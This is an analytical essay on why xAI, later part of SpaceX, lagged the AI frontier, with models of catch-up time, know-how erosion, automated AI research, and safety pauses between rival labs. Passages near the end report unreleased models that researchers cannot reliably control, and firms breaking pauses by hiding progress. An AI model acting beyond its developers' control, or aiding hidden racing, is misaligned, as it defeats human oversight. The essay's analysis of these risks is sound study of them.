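The AI business, which includes the social network X, had not run out of money. It lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and spent $12.7 billion on buildings and equipment that year, then another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

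xAI hadn't run out of chips either. It used less than half of Colossus's capacity in 2025, according to New York Times reporting cited in IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026). *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026), a column in Advisor Perspectives, says Grok used only 11% of the computing power at the original site because so few people wanted the chatbot. Downloads of Grok fell from 20 million in January 2026 to 8.3 million in April.

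Bloomberg found another reason, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. xAI had not built the original Colossus uniformly enough to work as part of a larger training cluster. In a large training run, mixed equipment can slow all the chips down. If Bloomberg is right, building Colossus in 122 days gave xAI a data centre early, but one it couldn't fully use for the job it most needed done. The rushed protein structures that Hill and Stein studied had a similar flaw. A comparison of construction costs would miss this loss, because the building was cheap and quick and the loss came later.

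xAI's idle chips are also evidence on whether compute can make up for a shortage of researchers, a question Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle with their data. If chips could easily replace researchers, a lab would always have a use for its spare chips. xAI apparently had no use for some of its chips, which suggests that chips don't easily replace researchers. But this is poor evidence, because the uneven hardware and the weak demand for Grok could also explain why the chips were idle.

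Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, reported that by mid-March nine of the 11 people who founded xAI with Musk had left, four of them since the start of February. About a dozen senior engineers had also left. The company reportedly paused Macrohard, its project to build an AI agent that could do any office job, when the project's leader left weeks after taking charge. Musk presented the departures as part of a planned reorganisation and said that some people suit the early stage of a venture better than later stages. But he also wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. By May the last two co-founders had left, according to the trade article *Musk: SpaceX Is Actively Seeking More AI Compute Customers* (2026).

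Recovering from losses like these takes time, whatever the budget. If an experienced researcher can train one newcomer every six months, as assumed earlier, a lab that loses half of its experienced people needs six months to recover, even if it fills every vacancy immediately. A lab that loses three-quarters of them needs a year. Nobody outside xAI knows what share of its know-how it lost. The departures can't fully explain why Grok slipped, because it was already slipping by the end of January, when at most five co-founders had left. Some of those who left later may have done so because Grok was slipping.

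### Renting to the leaders

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Three months later it began renting out the computers xAI had built to compete with Anthropic, which became its first big customer. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), the deal gave Anthropic all of the original Colossus, with more than 220,000 chips, while xAI kept working at Colossus II. In a June filing, SpaceX put the full arrangement at about 325,000 chips across both sites, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

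Google followed, agreeing to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. Robonomics' *SpaceX* quotes the contract from a later filing. Reflection AI, a start-up that makes open models, took a smaller share for $150 million a month (Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026)). Anthropic then rented much more. Anthropic's listing documents put the payments at about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, and at up to $120.5 billion in total through 2029, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026).

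Together the three customers would pay about $4.2 billion a month. In the third quarter, before most of those payments had started, SpaceX's AI revenue was $7.56 billion, almost ten times its level a year earlier (Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026)).

Rent on this scale can pay for a second attempt at the frontier, but it also makes research more expensive. Anthropic's original price works out to about $5.30 per chip per hour, and Google's, for roughly 110,000 chips, to about $11.50. A week-long experiment on 1,000 chips therefore costs SpaceX between $0.9 million and $1.9 million in lost rent, assuming it could have rented them out. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, the experiment costs little more than the electricity.

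The New York Times reported that Musk told staff that revenue per chip mattered more than benchmark scores. In August he temporarily renamed a group chat with hundreds of engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He threatened to fire anyone who wasted chips and began asking some engineers to report weekly on how they were using them, according to TechRadar's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*.

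SpaceX now profits from the leading labs' success, as Amazon and Microsoft do, so it may have less reason to hurry. Every chip it rents to Anthropic also helps Anthropic move faster. So Grok's slow progress could be partly a choice. I doubt this is the main explanation, because a company content with rental income wouldn't have spent $60 billion on a coding tool.

The rental income may also not last. Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice once fixed periods end in early 2027, and its executives reportedly told analysts that they would not extend the deal beyond the second quarter of that year. Musk replied that Anthropic was "extremely likely" to keep renting and wanted significantly more.

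### What $60 billion bought

X supplies Grok with about 350 million posts a day, which help it keep up with the news. But posts are much less useful for reinforcement learning than programmers' work, which a computer can check. In its filing, SpaceX called the data from AI-assisted coding "context-rich" and "verifiable", and listed programmers' requests, successive attempts and software design decisions.

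To get this data, SpaceX made an agreement in April 2026 with Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. SpaceX would supply Anysphere with compute, work with it on models, and have the option to buy it for $60 billion in shares. If SpaceX did not buy, it would owe $10 billion in fees, so buying would cost only $50 billion more than walking away. It completed the purchase in August.

Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion the previous November, so the price had doubled in five months. Barney would expect a seller to capture most of the value when it knows how badly the buyer needs its asset. Still, Cursor may have been worth more to SpaceX than to a bidder without chips, because Cursor needed them to train better models and SpaceX had plenty.

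The deal brought in staff as well as data. Two of Cursor's engineering leaders, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, had already moved to xAI in March, and Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, followed with the rest of the company. Buying a whole company is about the only way to buy a team's routines, since the people who share them arrive together. The routines may still not survive. SpaceX merged Cursor into its own coding tool, Grok Build, on 30 November, and Milich said the team had begun by rewriting the product from scratch (Business Insider Japan's *AIコーディングの主導権獲得を目指すSpaceX、CursorをGrok Buildに改称* (2026)).

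SpaceX also can't train Grok on everything in the data. Cursor became popular partly because programmers could choose between models from different companies, and Grok Build still offers models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When a programmer accepts code that Claude wrote, the session record includes Claude's output, and Anthropic's terms don't allow SpaceX to train Grok on it. SpaceX can presumably still learn from the programmer's request and whether the finished code passed its tests. But it can learn most freely from sessions that use Grok, and programmers have little reason to choose Grok while it is the weaker model.

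A company that serves every lab loses some of its value when one of them buys it. In August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November, because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement with stronger limits on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs (*OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026)). Meta had a similar experience when Google and OpenAI took work away from Scale AI.

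### Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.8

The first model of the second attempt, Grok 4.5, came out in July 2026, a year after Grok 4. Musk said it was roughly comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.7 but much faster, and SpaceX charged $2 per million input tokens against Anthropic's $5, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceXAI Is Closing In On Anthropic's AI Capabilities*. Grok 4.6 and 4.7 followed by late September. Musk said Grok 4.7 matched Opus 5.0 but not Opus 5.1, and that its handling of images and other media still needed fixing. Anthropic was already selling Opus 5.5 when Grok 4.7 came out. The comparisons with Opus are Musk's own, but they're modest enough to be believable. He also pointed to a ranking that put his company third in agentic coding, behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

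Grok 4.8 is a much larger model, with 2.5 trillion parameters. Its developers also replaced JAX, Google's free toolkit for neural networks, and SGLang, free software for running finished models, with their own C and C++ code for reinforcement learning and for serving users. Musk said the rewrite "took some extra time" (The News' *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*). Engineers from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, helped.

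Free software is one of the few things a latecomer can get immediately, so giving it up is an odd choice for a company in a hurry. The change could help later if the new code uses each chip more efficiently. It's also possible that the people who understood the old system had left, and their successors found it easier to start again than to learn how it worked. That is a guess, but it would be a typical result of losing tacit knowledge.

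On 10 November Musk reported that Grok 4.8 had finished pre-training, that its example answers for fine-tuning had needed a lot of cleaning, and that reinforcement learning was under way. When someone asked how it compared with Claude Opus 5.5, he replied "Not as good," according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). The same month Michael Nicolls, the president of SpaceX's AI division, reportedly told employees that they were falling behind Anthropic.

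Musk makes a lot of dated forecasts, several of which Asianet Newsable (2026) collected in September. They can be set beside what happened:

| Date in 2026 | Forecast | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| June | A completely new model every month for the rest of the year | Three models by late September, and apparently no general release since |
| Mid-September | Grok 4.8 finishes its initial training that week | Done by 10 November, with reinforcement learning still to finish |
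| 24 September | A model on the level of Claude Fable and GPT-6 in two to three months | Not yet; the period ends on 24 December |
| 24 September | "Pole position" in about six months | Due in late March 2027 |
| 10 November | Grok 5 beats Opus 5.5 in two or three months | Due between 10 January and 10 February 2027 |

In September, Musk expected to match the leaders' current models in two to three months, and nearly seven weeks later his estimate was the same. Neither Grok 4.8 nor Grok 5 appears to have had a general release by early December, although SpaceX told investors in June that it was already training Grok 5. When asked in September how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, meaning AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task, Musk answered that Grok 5 would be AGI, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026).

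If Musk's latest forecast comes true, Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 three and a half to five months after Anthropic released it. That gap would be smaller than in August, but Kimi K3 was about as close in July with far fewer chips, and Grok 4 had been much closer a year before that. Anthropic had also released a better model than Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, the day before Musk made the forecast.

### Is three years too young?

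Musk attributes the gap to his AI effort being younger than its rivals. xAI was about three years old in the autumn of 2026, while Anthropic was five and OpenAI nearly eleven. This is the simplest form of Dierickx and Cool's argument, and Musk has some experience of it from SpaceX, which took six years to put a rocket into orbit and thirteen to land a booster.

The dates don't fit the explanation very well. xAI was one month behind the frontier at age two and seven months behind at age three, so if age alone explained the gap, getting older would have made xAI worse. Anthropic led the Epoch index after about three years. Moonshot, as young as xAI, was closer to the frontier in the summer of 2026, although it probably had help from Claude's outputs. Know-how also goes out of date much faster in AI than in rocketry. At the average rate Tadepalli calculated, a 2019 method would need several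 hundred times the compute of a 2026 method for the same result, so OpenAI's early years can't be worth much to it now, except through the people and habits that remain from them.

A different version of Musk's argument is more convincing. A company's age matters less than how long it has been accumulating without a break, and xAI has had a very large break, since its co-founders have left and it has replaced much of its software. Counted from March 2026, when Musk announced the rebuilding, the effort is about nine months old and may well need more time. But then the delay comes from the restart, and xAI would have been better off keeping its original team and methods.

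The restart itself could have been a result of speed. A lab that hires very fast, doesn't settle who decides what, and builds its data centre in four months might expect to redo some of that work later. Bloomberg's account of the uneven hardware is the clearest sign of this. But xAI's troubles also look like the result of particular decisions. In its second attempt, SpaceX has ended a project on AI companions, moved engineers from a joint effort with Tesla to Grok, and broken up the 60-person team behind its image and video generator. Staff who worry about being dismissed for wasting chips may also avoid the uncertain experiments that research depends on. A slower company could have made the same choices, and there is no slower version of xAI to compare it with.

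Compute is the one asset where spending has clearly saved time. SpaceX's capacity grew from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in the year to June 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and reached 1.7 gigawatts by the end of September. Data from programmers began arriving almost as quickly, about four months after the first agreement with Cursor. It's too early to know how much either will improve Grok, since the first model SpaceX trained with full control of Cursor is probably Grok 4.7 or later.

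Meta's path resembles this one. Both companies had more chips than they knew how to use well, lost many of their researchers, and rebuilt their training software from scratch. But Meta mostly hired individual researchers, who could build on the engineering of its old lab, whereas SpaceX bought an entire company with its users and had much less in place to absorb it. Meta has got further, partly because it began sooner. Nine months into its rebuilding it had only Muse Spark, which trailed the leaders, and it took about fourteen months to come within a few weeks of the frontier on one index. On the same schedule, SpaceX would reach that point in May 2027, about two months after Musk hopes to be in the lead.

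## How long a leader's lead lasts

Meta and SpaceX are both chasing companies that keep improving. The single-firm formula gives the cost of reaching a fixed target by a deadline, so it can't show how long a latecomer will take to catch up with a leader that is still advancing.

### Chasing a moving target

A follower that is 12 months behind and works at the leader's speed stays 12 months behind. If it works s times as fast, it gains s − 1 months on the leader every month and catches up in 12/(s − 1) months. At s = 1.5, catching up takes 24 months, during which the follower makes 36 months of progress at the leader's pace, the 12 it lacked and the 24 the leader added. At s = 1.1, catching up takes ten years.

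Speed costs money. If λ is 0.5 and the follower gets as much progress from a dollar as the leader does, going s times as fast takes s² times the leader's budget:

| Follower's speed (leader = 1) | Months to catch up | Monthly budget (leader = 1) | Total, in months of the leader's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 48 | 1.6 | 75 |
| 1.5 | 24 | 2.25 | 54 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 54 |
| 5 | 3 | 25 | 75 |

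If the target is fixed and there are no overheads, a slower schedule is always cheaper. If the leader keeps advancing, a slow schedule can be expensive too, because the follower also has to match everything the leader does in the meantime. The cheapest speed is 1/(1 − λ) times the leader's, which is twice as fast at λ = 0.5 and five times as fast at λ = 0.8. A rich latecomer should therefore move faster than the leader, unless some of the work has a minimum duration.

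The largest companies could afford these sums. Spending four times as fast as Anthropic did on compute for its own use in the first half of 2026 would cost roughly $47 billion a year, a third of what Meta expects to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. But a latecomer rarely gets as much progress from a dollar as the leader does. If it gets half as much from the same budget, it has to spend sixteen times the leader's budget to go twice as fast. That would be about $190 billion a year, more than Meta's entire capital budget.

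A follower that only copies, and always reaches the leader's level four months late, never catches up. If the leader speeds up, the lag in months stays constant but the gap in capability grows. A five-month lag amounted to 2.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the frontier's pace before September 2024, and amounts to nearly 6 points at the pace since.

Most followers copy and also do their own research. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economics paper about pausing AI development, gives a simple way to combine the two. The follower's own research adds a steady amount each month, and copying closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. If the leader also moves steadily, the gap settles at:

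resting gap = (leader's pace − follower's own pace) / share of the gap copied each month

Suppose the leader gains 1.2 points a month, the follower's research alone would gain 0.6, and copying closes 10% of the gap each month. The gap then settles at 6 points, or five months of the leader's progress. It tends to return to that size because the follower has more to copy, and so improves faster, when it is further behind. These numbers were chosen to match Kimi K3's position in July 2026, so they aren't evidence, but they illustrate how a lag could stay at about five months for years while both sides work hard. The follower can overtake only if its own research is faster than the leader's.

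### When know-how wears out

Erosion also pulls rivals together. Suppose that each month

change in stock = spending^λ − δ × stock

where δ (delta) is the share of the stock that erodes. As in the earlier example of two firms that add the same amount each month, the gap between equal spenders shrinks by the share δ every month. It halves every ln 2/δ months, or roughly 0.7/δ.

Tadepalli's average for algorithmic progress gives a rough idea of δ in AI. If a lab that stops improving its algorithms needs 2.5 times as much compute to match its rivals after a year, its know-how has lost about 7.6% of its relative value per month, and the gap between labs that spend equally would halve every nine months. Over the plausible range of estimates, the gap would halve in four to 21 months. This conversion is loose because a lab's methods lose value mostly when other labs find better ones, not by decaying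 on their own.

When the firms spend different amounts, each firm's stock of know-how settles at spending^λ/δ, the level where new know-how just replaces what erodes. At λ = 0.5, a leader that spends four times as much as the follower ends up with only twice the stock, and it has to spend nine times as much to hold three times the stock. At λ = 0.8, spending four times as much gives the leader about three times the stock.

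Maintaining any given stock also costs more when δ is higher, which is why Dierickx and Cool thought leads were so hard to keep when know-how erodes quickly. They also argued that only a stock can make a threat to newcomers credible, because a firm can change its current spending at will, and that the threat weakens as the stock decays faster. By that reasoning, computing capacity under contract until 2029 should deter a newcomer more than a model that several labs will match within the year.

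But AI budgets keep growing. OpenAI's stock of chips grew 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, doubling about every six months. If the leader's and follower's budgets grow equally fast, the follower's lag settles at the time the leader's budget took to grow from the follower's current level to its own current level. This lag doesn't depend on λ, because a lower λ shrinks the follower's shortfall in know-how but slows the leader's growth in know-how by the same proportion, so the shortfall still takes the same number of months to cover.

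If budgets double every six months, a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute should be 12 months behind, and one with a tenth should be 20 months behind. Epoch AI describes the Chinese labs as having roughly a tenth of the frontier companies' compute, yet the best of them are only about five to eight months behind. The difference of roughly a year is a crude measure of their gains from copying, distillation and careful use of chips. By the same calculation, a latecomer that matches the leader's budget should eventually draw level if it uses the money equally well.

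### When know-how helps to build more

Asset mass efficiencies work against erosion, because a large stock makes it easier to add more. We can include them by letting progress depend on the existing stock:

progress = spending^λ × stock^φ

If φ (phi) is 0, the existing stock of know-how doesn't affect progress, and if φ is 1, doubling the stock doubles progress. The table below shows where a leader with 100 units of know-how and a follower with 50 stand after a year if both spend the same steady amount and lose nothing to erosion. In each row, the leader starts out adding 10 units a month.

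| φ | Leader after a year | Follower after a year | Leader's stock ÷ follower's | Follower's lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | 170 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 256 | 171 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 332 | 166 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 625 | 151 | 4.1 | 8.3 |

The leader started with twice the follower's stock. That ratio shrinks when φ is below 1, stays the same when φ = 1, and grows when φ is above 1.

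The lag in months doesn't change in any row. The follower spends as much as the leader did, so it goes through the same stages at the same speed, only later. When φ is above 1, each month of lag represents a growing difference in ability, so a customer comparing the two companies' current models would see the leader pulling away even though the lag is constant.

Human research seems to have a φ below 1, because new ideas get harder to find as a field advances. Tadepalli and others estimate λ/(1 − φ) from past progress and find positive values, which also imply a φ below 1. Relative gaps between labs should therefore fade, unless something else favours the leader, such as customer revenue that funds more research.

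### AI that does AI research

Automated research could make relative gaps between labs widen instead of fade. Suppose AI systems did all the work of researchers, and better algorithms let a lab run proportionally more of them on the same chips. The lab's research workforce would then grow in proportion to its know-how. Since progress depends on the workforce raised to the power λ, know-how would affect progress both directly and through the workforce, with a total exponent of φ + λ. If φ is 0.5, a λ of 0.4 gives a total of 0.9 and relative gaps still fade, while a λ of 0.6 gives 1.1 and they widen.

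The total is above 1 exactly when Tadepalli's ratio is above 1. Tadepalli's estimate is barely above 1 and other estimates fall on both sides, so the data don't settle whether the ratio for AI research is above 1. The calculation also assumes full automation and leaves out the chips that experiments need. If labs run short of those chips, as seems likely, extra AI researchers would add less and the total would be lower.

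Partial automation, by contrast, can speed up research without changing λ or φ. If coding agents speed up a lab's research by a factor of 1.7, as Kwa's figure implies under Greenblatt's formula, the lab makes 1.7 times as much progress at any level of spending. Large teams of identical agents may even lower λ. Agents could also shorten the cycle time. If they did the human work in the earlier chain of ten experiments overnight, the chain would take about twenty weeks instead of thirty.

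A faster pace gives the leader a lasting advantage only if its rivals can't get the same tools. Suppose the leader's internal model speeds up its research by a factor of 1.7, and the best model it sells speeds up a follower's by 1.5. In a year, the leader would add about a month and a half of its own progress to its lead. If the follower had no such tools, the leader would add nearly five months. The growth of the lead therefore depends on how much better the leader's private model is than the one it sells.

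Google's experience suggests that the effect is still modest. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was taking over some parts of the work. According to the Russian-language news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes that staff handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and diagnosed problems in training. The lab based its assessment partly on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists.

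DeepMind also tracks Gemini's progress with an internal index built from 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and investment, not to help from AI.

Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, was much more enthusiastic. He told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). He also credited it for faster model development, according to *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (Mint, 2026). He gave no figure for the size of the effect, as the Chinese-language report *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升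 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (unwire.hk, 2026) pointed out.

The two accounts may both be true. A 30% rise in pace would feel like a major change inside a lab, but half a year of noisy scores would be too little data to tell it from chance. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after Google had released more models, but he was promoting them and the report has numbers, so the report is better evidence. Even if AI had caused the whole 30% and only Google had benefited, Google would have needed twenty months to close a six-month lag. It was back in first place within about three months, so AI can explain only a small part of its recovery.

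Google's case also shows that leaders aren't the only ones who benefit, since its own models were helping it try to regain ground. Followers can also use their rivals' tools. According to Second Thoughts, engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Anthropic's Claude to Google's own coding tools in the spring, and several reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch. But at the time they couldn't use Anthropic's best model, Mythos.

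That difference may have grown. In November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones (Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* summarises the report). An unreleased version of Claude had helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped prove hundreds of other mathematical results. A follower can't rent these models, distil them or study what they do. If they are also much better at AI research, the private share of the leaders' advantage is larger than in the example above.

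But researchers hadn't found reliable ways to control the models, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders wanted to stop training new models altogether. A lab that doesn't trust a model may not let it rewrite the lab's training software, and so may not get the model's full value. Anthropic also said it may slow or withhold releases even at a commercial cost, and it had already delayed pre-training of a recent model to strengthen security.

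### The record since GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and for most of that year no other lab had a model as good. The first draft of *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), from September 2023, described a market with a single clear leader. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

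The 16 labs had matched a target that was 20 months old, and OpenAI had moved on. Its best model in November 2024 would have beaten the original GPT-4 in about 71% of comparisons. But its lead over its current rivals was small:

| Lab | Best model, November 2024 | Score | OpenAI's chance of winning a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-4o | 1340 | |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1303 | 55% |
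| xAI | Grok-2 | 1290 | 57% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1286 | 58% |

OpenAI defended its position with seven updates in under 20 months, several of them released soon after a rival took first place. Over the same period it cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92%. Korinek and Vipra thought that the labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, as economists would expect when several firms sell close substitutes. A short technical lead therefore earned little profit by itself. OpenAI's lead in users and revenue lasted longer than its lead in quality.

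Korinek and Vipra took xAI's rise into the top three, 17 months after its founding, as a sign of how open the frontier was to anyone willing to spend enough. xAI later lost ground, which shows that reaching the frontier once doesn't secure a place there.

First place has continued to change hands. Nine models took the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index between September 2024 and March 2026, about two months apart on average. All nine came from OpenAI or Google, though Anthropic has held the top score at other times. These three companies have stayed ahead of the others for years, even though each model's lead has lasted weeks or months.

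Results from October 2026 are consistent with this. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* reports scores on an index of finance, coding, legal and tax work that weights each field by its share of the American economy. Argon scored 68.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 67.0%, GPT-6 Astra 63.1%, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max 58.2% and SpaceX's Grok 4.7 55.0%. The top three were less than six points apart, and the two latecomers, Meta and SpaceX, were five to fourteen points behind them. Google published these figures to launch Argon, so it probably chose tests that suited the model.

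### Why the same companies stay in front

Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, thinks that early success makes later success more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic each began with a strong team, a well-placed product and some luck, and their success then attracted investors, customers and talented staff. Newman argues that AI automating research can't explain their lead, because the two companies were ahead for several years before AI tools were good enough to matter. Automated research would add to their existing advantage.

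In asset-stock terms, Newman's loop is interconnectedness, since revenue and reputation help know-how grow. The loop would let the leaders afford the upkeep needed to offset erosion. In spring 2026, Newman forecast that at least one of the two would stay in the lead for the next few years. That has held so far, though Google briefly took first place in November. Newman was less accurate about the latecomers. He saw no obvious reason to believe that Meta would ever produce a cutting-edge general-purpose model, but five months after the essay, Meta came second on a respected index.

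Epoch AI puts more weight on compute, which it considers the main factor in who can compete at the frontier. It attributes the followers' roughly constant lag to a roughly constant compute gap. The companies with the most compute, OpenAI and Google, also developed many of the most important ideas, it notes, including reasoning models. Epoch doubted that the gap with China would narrow much in the next two or three years, given export controls and China's difficulty making enough chips domestically. The chief executive of Zhipu, the Chinese lab now known as Z.ai, said the gap may be widening.

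Epoch AI also expects automated research to depend on compute. A lab with ten times the chips can run ten times as many automated researchers, so its lead in ability could grow even if its lead in compute stays the same. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from automated research were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and that this would probably change within a few years.

If compute mostly determines a lab's progress, Meta and SpaceX should eventually catch up with the leaders, because they have about as much of it. Meta's progress fits this prediction reasonably well, but SpaceX's doesn't, since xAI left so many of its chips idle. Compute seems to limit labs that already know how to use it, while labs without that knowledge run into other limits first.

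Others think the leaders' advantage is shrinking. *The Warring States Period*, an essay written for investors in the summer of 2026, compares AI to the centuries when rival Chinese states fought for supremacy. Its author had expected the huge cost of training to concentrate profits in a few companies. A year later, after SpaceX's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, the author counted ten large labs: five American, four Chinese, and Mistral. Barriers to entry hadn't fallen, but the author had underestimated how much money investors and parent companies would put into challengers and how quickly first place could change hands.

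On this view, money lets a company try repeatedly but doesn't guarantee success. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX can each fail several times and try again, which a start-up usually can't. The author expected model quality to stop protecting anyone, so companies would compete on distribution, cost and customer relationships. The exception would be a lab that achieved decisive self-improvement, since it would then attract capital and talent.

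These explanations are compatible because they mostly concern different leads. The record's rotation among companies shows that a lead in models is short, as we'd expect when know-how erodes quickly and followers copy. Newman and Epoch AI explain why some companies keep producing the next leading model. Only three of the ten labs with enough money to keep trying have regularly reached the top.

### The lead as time for safety

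A leader can also use up its lead by pausing to work on safety. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August, soon voiced support. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts the episode. How long one company or country can pause without being overtaken depends on its lead.

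Gan measures this with a special case of catch-up time, the number of months a leader could halt immediately and still be ahead. It is usually longer than the lag. When the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy each month, until only its own research is closing the gap. The formula is

catch-up time = ln(1 + c × gap / a) / c

where c is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and a is the follower's own monthly progress. In the earlier example, the gap was 6 points, c was 10% and a was 0.6 points. The follower was five months behind, but it would need about seven months to reach a leader that had stopped.

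Gan applies the idea to two countries approaching much more powerful AI. Compute doubles every six months and λ is 0.5. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. The follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the 12 months is an input, not a finding. To make the figures fit, Gan's model needs copying to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. The catch-up time then changes with the circumstances:

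| Situation | Months a leader could halt and stay ahead |
|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, relying mostly on copying | 12.0 |
| The same follower, if its copying were half as fast | 14.9 |
| The same follower, after both countries have paused for 12 months | 8.6 |
| The same follower, after both have paused for 24 months | 5.7 |
| Follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader and no copying | 4.4 |

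A follower with equal compute is the most dangerous, because its own research doesn't slow as it gets closer. If a leader six months ahead pauses, this follower catches up in less than six months because it has more compute than the leader had when it covered the same ground. The leader could pause almost three times as long with a six-month lead over a follower that relies on copying. This gives leaders a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to prevent distillation.

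Time matters for safety in this model partly because safety research also has time compression diseconomies. Half of the learning happens at its usual pace whatever a lab spends, and the other half grows with the square root of the compute used. A leader that pauses and moves all its research compute into safety uses eleven times as much compute on safety as usual but learns only about 2.2 times as fast. A company with no lead could try to do the same safety work faster by spending more, but it would get much less for its money.

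Gan estimates how much a pause would reduce risk, starting from the scenario's assumption that a leader racing alone has a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance is 80% if both countries race and 29% if the leader spends its full 12-month lead on safety research. The 29% figure assumes that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. If the follower keeps going, the leader's pause only lowers the chance from 99% to 94%. Gan stresses that the percentages depend on assumed inputs, but they suggest that a lead protects the world only if the winner can also end the danger from other countries.

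Slowing down can also raise the risk of catastrophe. Gan finds that a cap on monthly risk makes the leader safer if it is alone, but raises the total chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97% if a follower is racing it. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when models are most powerful, which lets the follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. Spreading the delay over the whole period works better. If the leader puts 5% of its compute into capabilities research and 25% into safety throughout, the chance falls to 41%.

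Gan treats each country as having a single frontier, and so overstates how long any one company could pause. Anthropic's lead over the best Chinese labs may be five months or more, but OpenAI is almost level with Anthropic. A leader that paused alone would lose first place to its nearest American rival within weeks. The leading American companies could use the longer lead only by pausing together.

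A shared pause also gets harder to sustain the longer it lasts, because both sides' stocks of chips keep growing and either side could break the agreement and overtake the other sooner. In Gan's main example, the two countries can afford enough monitoring to deter cheating for about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, it could never start.

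Fudenberg and Koh study two competing firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Development is dangerous only when the more advanced firm is ahead of a steadily improving safety standard, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If the danger is slight, both firms race. If it is severe, the leader moves some distance ahead of the standard, then stops until the standard or the other firm catches up. If the danger is moderate, either pattern can occur, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

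In this analysis, firms find it harder to sustain restraint when models are hidden. If rivals see a firm's progress only after a delay, the firm can break a pause and build a larger lead before anyone responds, and a longer delay makes this more tempting. Stronger models that leading labs keep internal, like those Axios described, would lengthen the delay.
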